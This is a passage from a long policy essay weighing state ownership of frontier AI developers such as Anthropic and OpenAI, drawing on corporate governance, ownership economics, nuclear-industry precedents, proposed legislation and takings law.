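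On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic gave up nothing by making this promise, and nobody can check whether it will keep it until the company has to choose between safety and those pressures. Shareholders could sue over a false statement of fact, but American courts often treat broad promises like this one as too vague to support a claim.

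In September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's who check whether the company follows its safety practices. OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such evaluators could confirm that a training run had stopped.

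Some evidence already suggests that giving outsiders access to AI companies produces findings that are awkward for those companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company calling for a slowdown would be unlikely to want to publicise that.

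Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but the evaluators are there at the company's invitation and lack a bank supervisor's legal powers. If managers put profit first, the evaluators can report it but cannot order them to stop.

### Who can overrule whom

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary American company run it mainly for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty protects directors who choose a safer course at the shareholders' expense, but it rarely compels them to do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding, and not the potential victims of an accident, can sue to enforce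 the duty.

Anthropic adds a set of special shares, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes.

| Holder | Shares | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors | Class A | One vote per share |
| The seven founders, through a jointly held company | One Class F share | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
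| Other employees | Class E | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| Mainly strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Class N | None, except where the law requires it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. If the managers released a model recklessly, the trustees could replace a majority of the directors, and the new board could dismiss Amodei. That threat may encourage caution, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. The trustees also have to learn of the danger in time, and much of what they know presumably comes from the company.

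Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust as long as they stay united and have the employees' support, according to thezvi. If fewer than three founders remain in the jointly held company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

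Anthropic's structure removes most of the pressure that public shareholders could exert by voting. Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that the structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. But the founders still have a stake in the share price, and computing bills would limit even a board that cared nothing for profit.

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and can appoint and remove its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company. A committee of the foundation can halt a release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this rule restrains the profit motive more firmly than Anthropic's arrangement does.

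Critics doubt the foundation's independence. When OpenAI restructured, the foundation's board had almost the same members as the company's, so its directors were largely supervising themselves. Most of the foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares, so it would have less to give away if their price fell.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about any particular model, so it doesn't clearly show profit overriding safety. But the directors, who had full legal control of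 OpenAI, could not enforce their decision when most of the staff were ready to leave.

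## Whether a state owner would put safety first

Nationalisation would remove the shareholders who profit when a dangerous model is released early, but the state owner would face military, electoral and budgetary pressures instead. Publicly owned plants in the United States have broken environmental and safety rules slightly more often than private ones. The US government's nuclear weapons plants contaminated their surroundings for decades, and secrecy kept people living nearby from finding out. The fifth premise, that a state owner would put public safety before profit, therefore holds only if the government wants safety and lets a separate body enforce it.

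### Safety that nobody can write into a contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. The model starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. A prison contract can specify the number of guards, but not how good their judgement should be when a fight breaks out. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. If the government could describe everything it wanted in advance, it would get the same result from an employee as from a contractor.

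In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps all the savings. He has to bargain with the government to get paid for better quality, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. He gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could carry out part of his idea without him.

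Suppose the manager of an AI laboratory could put $10 million worth of effort into devising a cheaper way to test models (the figures are invented). The new method would save $100 million but make the models less safe, a loss that the public values at $95 million. The net gain of $5 million would not justify $10 million of effort. A private owner would still do it, because they would come out $90 million ahead, while a public manager would not, because they would get no more than $2.5 million.

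Now suppose the same effort could produce a better test, worth $30 million to the public after its costs. A private owner would get half, $15 million, and would develop it. So would a public manager whom the government could not replace. But if a replacement could deliver half of the improvement, the original manager could bargain only over the other half. He would get $7.5 million, too little to justify his effort, so the public laboratory would not get the better test.

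The table gives the general result. Here c′ is the saving from one more dollar of effort on cutting costs, b′ is the quality lost through that effort, β′ is the gain from one more dollar of effort on quality, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government cannot obtain without the manager.

| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
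| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner does not account for the damage that further cost-cutting does to quality, so he cuts costs too far. The public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Public ownership is better if cost-cutting does great damage, provided that new ideas for improving quality matter little or that public managers are about as keen as private owners to find them.

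A frontier developer easily meets the condition about damage. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves, but skipping a safety test could contribute to a catastrophe that costs thousands of times more than the test. AI safety also depends heavily on new ideas, which favours private owners only if someone pays them for those ideas. In the model, the government pays for better quality, but a frontier developer's customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The model therefore does not clearly favour either state or private ownership of AI companies.

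A rulebook might not be enough. Hart and colleagues point out that a regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. A rule that requires tests for help with biological weapons, for example, doesn't cover failures that nobody has imagined. Explicit rules also have to be enforced. Hart and colleagues describe a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator, ESMOR, won the contract with a low bid. The contract turned out to allow ESMOR to hire guards who had previously watched over goods in warehouses. ESMOR also trained them less than the contract required, and the government failed to make it comply. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

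The same article favours having private companies make weapons, because buyers can specify and test how a weapon performs, but it favours public control of the nuclear arsenal. A private owner of nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency or threaten to use them. A government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him, but it could not dismiss a contractor until he broke the contract, which might be too late. This seems to me a stronger argument for state control of the most dangerous AI than the one about cutting costs.

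A licensing agency would have much of the same power if it could halt a release on suspicion, without proving that the developer had broken a rule.

Public managers may also have weak incentives because they lack control and have softer budgets, according to *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to the 1997 model. A public body with a soft budget can expect more money when it overspends. This would let a state laboratory pay for three more months of testing, but it would also let the laboratory survive an accident that would close a private company.

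### What a government wants instead of profit

Hart and colleagues first assume a politician who serves society, and then drop the assumption. A politician who takes bribes sells too much to private owners because buyers will pay him to sell, and one who wants jobs for his supporters keeps too much in public ownership, so neither bases the decision on safety.

For AI, military aims are probably the most important. A president who believes that China is a few months behind has a reason to deploy a new model quickly, even if it earns nothing. Officials can see the value of a lead over a rival more easily than the value of extra testing, because they don't see the accidents that testing prevents.

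Elections shorten the period that officials care about. If a model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of one during a four-year presidential term is about 0.4%. Voters would notice slower growth or more expensive services much sooner. Many potential victims cannot vote in American elections because they live abroad or are not yet born.

In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $5 billion in profit and prevented $10 billion of expected harm, $1 billion of it to shareholders and $9 billion to other people. If the US government owned the company, it would bear the shareholders' $1 billion. If Americans bore a third of the other $9 billion and the government counted only harm to its own citizens, it would value the delay at $4 billion, less than the lost profit, and would release the model immediately, as the private owner would. It would delay only if Americans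 bore more than four-ninths of the $9 billion.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that a private company can often pass the cost of a new rule on to its customers, while a public agency must win political support for higher charges or spending. An agency also has to balance safety against other goals, such as keeping its service affordable. A state AI company could face the same difficulty if Congress wanted both cheap models and expensive tests.

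### Nuclear plants after a change of owner

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. The utilities had charged regulated prices, but the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

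Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) tested this by comparing the sold reactors with those the utilities kept, before and after the sales. This comparison removes the effect of changes that applied to all reactors, such as a new national rule. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors, which had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, so the safety gains did not come from running them less.

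Hausman suggests that the buyers improved maintenance because a reactor earns a great deal while it runs and nothing during a shutdown. The utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they may have lost less from an outage.

The improvement is uncertain because unsafe events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns, which were statistically insignificant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious reading is that the sales did not make these measures of safety worse.

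The study also provides little direct evidence about state ownership. Most of the sellers were investor-owned utilities (Karney 2019, *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*), so Hausman was comparing two kinds of private owner. Her result is evidence against the idea that a profit-seeking owner must be careless. But she warns that the result depends on a strong regulator able to shut unsafe plants, that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one.

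American AI developers face no regulator comparable to the nuclear regulator. If Congress created one, a company that could lose $5 billion from a three-month suspension would have a reason to prevent incidents that might cause it. A state laboratory funded by an annual grant would feel that threat less, as the utilities did.

### How public bodies follow the rules

Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private owners of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About a tenth of the power plants, nearly a fifth of the hospitals and almost nine in ten of the water utilities were public. They controlled for differences between states and years, local poverty and unemployment, and features of the facilities, such as where a water utility got its water.

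| Outcome | Public owners compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air-pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air-pollution violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of drinking-water health standards | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | About 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after an air-pollution violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
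| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The last row gives a difference in percentage points, while the others give relative differences, some of which are small in absolute terms. For example, about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had serious violations in a typical year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution sample to all kinds of facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities varied widely. Public bodies may also take on harder work, since they often have to provide a service where no company will.

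The failures to test and report are the most relevant result for AI, because an AI law would probably rely on similar duties, such as testing a model before release and reporting incidents. A utility can take its samples on time even when it cannot control how dirty its river is. The study gives some reason to expect a state developer to perform such duties slightly worse than a private one.

These results are weaker evidence about catastrophes, which are very different from a late water sample. Most of the public bodies were also local, and a federal AI company would have far more money and attention than a town's waterworks. The results are still hard to reconcile with the assumption that removing the profit motive makes an organisation follow safety rules, though they do not prove that a state owner would be dangerous.

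### Hanford and Rocky Flats

American nuclear weapons plants are a closer precedent, because the federal government owned them and regarded their work as vital to national security. One of them, Hanford, made plutonium from 1944 to 1987. In its early years the plant released radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures and passed into milk. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of it, hundreds of times as much as escaped from the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The military wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from a distance.

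People living downwind learned of this experiment only in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of documents under public pressure. A federally funded study later found no link between residents' estimated doses and thyroid disease. The releases may therefore have done less harm than residents feared, but the officials who approved the experiment in 1949 could not have known that.

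Hanford's operators stored liquid waste in 177 underground tanks. Most had a single wall and were meant to last only a few decades. Dozens have probably leaked, and about a million gallons have escaped into the ground. The clean-up began in 1989 and will take decades more. The Department of Energy estimates that it will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for bombs from 1952 to 1989. In 1957 a fire burned through filters that kept plutonium out of the air, and officials did not warn the public. After another large fire in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in soil outside the plant, some of it from leaking drums of waste.

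Self-regulation helps explain why this went on for so long. The Atomic Energy Commission and the agencies that replaced it set the plants' production targets, wrote their safety rules and checked their compliance. An official who stopped production over a leak would have held up his own agency's main work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors from 1975, but it generally had no authority over the weapons plants.

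Secrecy protected this arrangement from criticism. The secrecy had a military purpose, because an enemy who knew how much plutonium Hanford made could estimate the number of American bombs. But officials also used it to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo called for keeping documents about human experiments secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to legal claims.

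Private contractors ran both plants, so state ownership was not the only cause. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, and three years later the contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Private chemical companies also dumped toxic waste in those decades. Unlike a bankrupt company, the government has at least been able to pay for its clean-up.

A government laboratory could treat a dangerous AI incident the way the 1957 fire was treated. Private developers can also be slow to disclose incidents, as Google was. But Anthropic had to describe its failures to investors, and an employee of a private company can usually reveal a failure without committing a crime, while one who revealed a classified failure at a state laboratory could go to prison.

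### The Trump administration as owner

If the government took over these companies soon, President Trump would appoint their leaders. His administration has already fought Anthropic over how the armed forces may use its models. The company refused to allow every lawful use because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to Nolan, Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

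The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

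The government has a serious argument, which anyone who favours democratic control of AI should find at least partly persuasive. Unlike Anthropic's managers, Congress and the president answer to voters, and an army can hardly let each supplier decide which lawful operations to support. The dispute also concerned particular uses of a model rather than the testing that might prevent an accident, so it does not show that the Pentagon would skip safety tests.

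Private ownership allowed Anthropic to refuse to remove the restrictions, explain its reasons in public and go to court. If Congress had turned it into a federal agency, officials could have ordered its managers to remove the restrictions and dismissed those who objected. An agency has no right of free speech against the government it belongs to, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

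Trump has also opposed slowing AI down. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That same month, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Had the government owned both companies, their managers would have needed its consent, or at least its tolerance, to slow down or pause training.

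A later president might be far more cautious than the companies. The takeover would last longer than one administration, so its effect on safety would depend on a series of elections. Private owners' attitudes also change, as Anthropic's dropped promise to pause showed, but several companies are unlikely to all change course at once.

### A public laboratory with a different purpose

Schneier and Sanders want the United States to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail financially, and to change the companies' purpose rather than just replace their shareholders. In their view, both companies began with founders who feared that corporate competition would make AI unsafe, but then gave in to the same market incentives.

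Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become public utilities, like those that supply water or electricity, under local or regional ownership. Strict rules would govern how the utilities balanced low charges against raising money for new equipment. They note that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

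This plan could make AI safer. The laboratory would aim to make AI useful instead of trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would avoid some of the most dangerous research. Scientists would cooperate instead of working for companies that compete to impress investors with ever larger models. Congress could limit the resources spent on training according to the costs and benefits to the public. Outsiders would be able to examine the most important models, which would make failures like those at Hanford harder to hide.

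One objection is that a state owner would simply pursue military power. The plan's answer is that Congress could write a civilian purpose into the law, as it did when it created separate agencies for space exploration and health research. That might work well for a laboratory that trained modest models for hospitals and schools, but it would be harder to keep the armed forces away from the most capable system in the world, particularly if the president appointed the laboratory's director.

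Openness could also conflict with safety. Publishing test results lets outsiders find mistakes, but releasing the model itself could give criminals a tool that nobody can take back. A public laboratory would need to disclose how it tested a dangerous model without releasing it. Schneier and Sanders do not explain how it would decide what to release.

A state owner might also struggle to keep its best safety researchers. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let any who were dissatisfied leave. If the best ones left for a private rival, the public laboratory would be less able to recognise danger in its own models. And if it stopped pursuing general intelligence, competitors in America and China could continue. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

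In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer rejects public ownership in every form. He treats competition as a process of discovery, in which companies try rival ideas and customers help show which ones work. Under public ownership, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this to weaken innovation and American competitiveness. He also sees a threat to free speech, an understandable concern given that millions of people use AI to answer questions about politics.

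Thierer's point about discovery applies to safety as well as to new products. Several laboratories trying different methods are more likely to find a good one than a single laboratory with one approved plan. In the 1997 model, public managers also have less to gain from better ideas. But companies compete by releasing models quickly, and a discovery process works badly when the first serious mistake could harm millions of people. Although customers can reject a chatbot that gives poor answers, their choices cannot undo a catastrophe that another company's customer has caused.

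Thierer argues that broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the problems more sensibly. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants state ownership in order to share AI companies' profits or require safety tests. It answers Schneier and Sanders less completely, because requiring a company to test its models does not change what the company is trying to build. A government could try to change what gets built by founding a public laboratory alongside the private ones, which would preserve the competition Thierer favours but would not end the race.

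### Regulating a company that the state owns

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted in 1977 that the government could regulate itself, for reasons that Konisky and Teodoro build on. A fine on a public body takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Closing the body may be unthinkable if people depend on it. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not realistically threaten to shut down the navy. A public body also has allies in government who can help it escape a rule.

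In the 1970s, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases over environmental law that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It then obtained an exemption from Congress. A state AI company could seek a similar exemption by arguing that a safety rule was helping China.

If the government had paid $1 trillion for a developer, a regulator that blocked the developer's main product would reduce the value of a public investment. It might also anger a president who had promised that the purchase would pay for itself. When the same officials control the company and write its rules, they can relax the rules for its benefit or tighten them for its private competitors.

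In the 1970s, Congress made one new agency responsible for developing civilian nuclear power and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for its safety (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The commission has licensed reactors owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority as well as private ones, so the state can regulate what it owns. Even with the roles separated, rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the commission's staff, according to Rothwell.

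An AI regulator would need the power to stop a training run or a release, because fines mean little to a company that the Treasury will reimburse. Its inspectors would need security clearances and direct access to the company's models and records, or secrecy would keep them out, as it did at the weapons plants. It would also need engineers good enough to challenge the developer's, and funding that neither the company nor its supporters in government could easily cut.

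The regulator's legal independence from the president would matter most, and it is hard to guarantee. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said he was given no cause. Regulators who expect the same treatment would hesitate to close an AI laboratory that the president controls.

Enforcement from outside the federal government could help. Washington state is a party to the 1989 agreement that sets deadlines for cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site, and it can take the Department of Energy to court for missing them. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because the federal government had not consented to such penalties. Later that year, Congress consented to them for hazardous waste. A law nationalising an AI company could likewise let states inspect it and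 sue over broken safety rules.

Congress could give a regulator nearly all of these powers over a private developer too. The regulator's task would be easier than with a state-owned company, because it could threaten the developer's profits, and even its survival, without punishing taxpayers or defying a president who controls the company.

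## What a takeover would require in law and money

Nationalising Anthropic would require an act of Congress, because the president could not seize the company on his own authority. The government would also have to pay the owners, about $1.7 trillion at the share price of early December 2026. Other forms of public ownership would cost less, but the cheapest would give the government no say over which models a developer releases.

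### Four degrees of ownership

| Form | Who decides on releases | Who loses money if the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | The existing managers | Private shareholders, and the state up to the value of its stake |
| Large stake with votes | The managers, under a board that the state can influence or block | Private shareholders and the state, in proportion to their holdings |
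| Temporary state management | Managers whom the state appoints or supervises | The old shareholders first, then lenders, including the state if it lent money |
| Full purchase | The state | The state, up to the price it paid and any money it adds later |

None of these forms obliges the state to pay accident victims what the company cannot. That would take a separate law.

In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a plan to give the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued those shares at $42.6 billion, and at OpenAI's November valuation they would be worth $62.5 billion. Other leading American developers would also contribute 5% to a fund modelled on the one that invests Alaska's oil money. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman first pitched the idea to the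 administration in early 2025. The plan might need an act of Congress, and by early December nobody had announced a deal.

A 5% holding would not let the government block a release, but the government was already influencing releases without owning any shares. Ziady reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. In June Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive, and restored it after satisfying officials about safety.

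Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the 5% as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. It also raises the problem of how the public would avoid the losses if AI shares fell. A fall would matter little if the government had paid nothing for the shares. The greater danger is that officials would be lenient with a company whose shares the government held.

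Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, tries to prevent this by keeping the shares away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. A separate fund would hold them, with its votes capped or suspended. The state would promise not to rescue developers, waive their liability or favour them in procurement. The promise not to rescue them is probably the weakest part, because a later Congress could break it, and would want to if hospitals and the armed forces depended on the failing company's models. The fund would also do nothing for people who want public ownership as a way to make AI safer, because Kalash designed it to be passive.

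A government can hold a veto over a company while owning almost none of its shares. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block some corporate decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for similar shares in AI companies, which would carry a veto for use when public safety is threatened. One such share could give the government more control over releases than a 5% non-voting stake.

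### Senator Sanders's half

Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares instead of cash. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the company would have to issue new shares to pay it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company, so $10,000 of Anthropic stock would be worth roughly $5,000.

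The tax covers every class of share, which is important at Anthropic because the founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the company had to issue a copy of that share to the government, and the two shares split those votes equally, the government would have half of all votes, with about 25% from the copy and about 25% from its half of the other shares. The founders would be left with about 25%. The government could then block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.

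A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One member would have to be an expert in AI safety, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

The commission would also appoint directors to each company's board. These directors would have to pursue the commission's goals, including public safety, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders could not sue them for it. A director could, for example, argue for a $20 billion testing programme that loses money for shareholders without having to claim that it benefits them. Managers would still make the daily decisions about models.

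The bill also has a safety advantage over buying a single developer. The commission would own half of every large American developer, so it would gain little when one took customers from another by releasing a model early. American Action Forum considers this common ownership a threat to competition, and notes that federal law generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies. The bill prohibits the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, and courts would have to decide whether that rules out an agreement to slow down together. Such an agreement might be the commission's most useful contribution to safety.

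Sanders says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI valuations fell (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). He is right in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but Americans would come to rely on the income. The fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, about $350 billion at first, or more than $1,000 per person. Anthropic could contribute little from profits, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares each year to fund the payments, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. A commission worried about the annual payment might also become less willing to delay a profitable model.

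TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10% of any listed company. The fund invests Norway's oil money for a return, whereas Sanders also wants control of the AI companies.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, and Trump could veto it. Trump likes the idea of a public stake but has not endorsed taking half.

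### Managing a company that is failing

Congress has given American regulators the power to take over a failing bank in a weekend, but no such power over a software company. An AI developer that could not pay its debts would normally go to bankruptcy court, and its managers would usually keep running it under the court's supervision.

The government could still gain control by lending money on strict terms. In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion at a high interest rate and demanded 79.9% of the company in return. The government also replaced the chief executive. Japan's rescue of Tokyo Electric Power similarly gave a public fund control in return for new money. A government lending to a failing AI developer could also require a veto over releases as a condition of the loan.

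Temporary control is much harder to justify when the company is healthy, and the government may have to pay for any losses it causes. In 1943, the government seized the country's coal mines to end a strike, then ordered a wage increase. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made it compensate one mining company for the resulting loss of $2,241.26. If the government took over Anthropic for six months and withdrew its best model, the same principle could make taxpayers liable for billions of dollars in lost revenue.

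### What a president could do without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept their property, and their presidents went on running the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving the US president that power in 1947.

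A president who ordered officials to take over OpenAI would probably lose for the same reason. He could argue that a dangerous AI model is a more urgent threat than a strike, but Truman also claimed an emergency, with soldiers in combat and short of ammunition. Justice Jackson wrote in an influential separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. An act of Congress would therefore make a takeover much easier to defend in court.

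A president would most likely invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. He can also direct scarce materials and services towards national defence, lend money to suppliers, and install government equipment in private factories. He could plausibly use the act to give the Pentagon priority access to Anthropic's computing power. It is much less clear whether he could force the company to build a model it does not already sell.

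The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a frontier AI company. The original version allowed the government to requisition some property needed for defence, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The act also protects companies from liability for damage that results from obeying an order under it, which looks like the protection Karp thinks the developers want. But it did not protect the chemical companies that the government ordered under the act to make Agent Orange, a herbicide that the army sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued, and the companies settled for $180 million. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). It held that the act gives companies a defence in court but does not entitle them to reimbursement.

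Trump has mostly avoided these legal limits by getting companies to agree. His administration has negotiated stakes in 41 businesses without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* found that 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced and 15 had closed. The largest was for about 10% of the chip maker Intel, whose chief executive agreed to it days after Trump called on him to resign.

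In late November Trump said that perhaps he should seek a stake in Nvidia too. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia does not need the help (Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)). A Senate defence bill would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. Anthropic's founders would have to consent to a similar deal, and they have already taken the administration to court once.

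### What shareholders could claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts usually interpret this as the market price on the day of the taking. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the companies and pay nothing would therefore be unconstitutional.

Karp predicted that a developer's value would collapse if it offered half of itself to the government. But if a government frightened investors by announcing a purchase, it could not buy at the lower price, because courts disregard changes in value caused by the planned taking.

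Sanders's bill calls its 50% charge an excise tax and avoids the word "taking". The Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings, and Congress could certainly impose a heavy cash tax on AI companies. Opponents would answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support the price. The Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government owed compensation. A demand for half of a company's shares looks more like the raisin programme than like an ordinary tax, especially as the government wants the votes attached to the shares. If the courts agreed, the government would owe about $7 trillion in compensation, which is as much as the fund would be worth.

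Opponents could also argue that the charge is really a tax on property. The Constitution requires Congress to divide such a tax among the states by population, which would be practically impossible since the companies are concentrated in a few states. The outcome is hard to predict because no court has ruled on a federal tax like this one.

Daily Maverick describes a podcast discussion in which technology investors suggested a government stake of 5–10% as a condition of doing business in the United States. *Horne*, the raisin case, counts against this milder idea too. The government argued that growers had accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special privilege for which the government can demand property in return.

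Shareholders in a failed company have a much weaker claim. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars over the 2008 rescue. In 2015 a trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand ownership in return for its loan, but he awarded Starr nothing because, without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and Starr's shares would have been worthless. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Starr could not bring the claim, because any claim belonged to AIG, whose board had accepted the terms.

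A shareholder in an AI developer that had just caused a $10 trillion disaster would be in Starr's position, but an Anthropic shareholder today would not, because the company can pay its bills and needs no rescue.

### The price and the contracts that come with it

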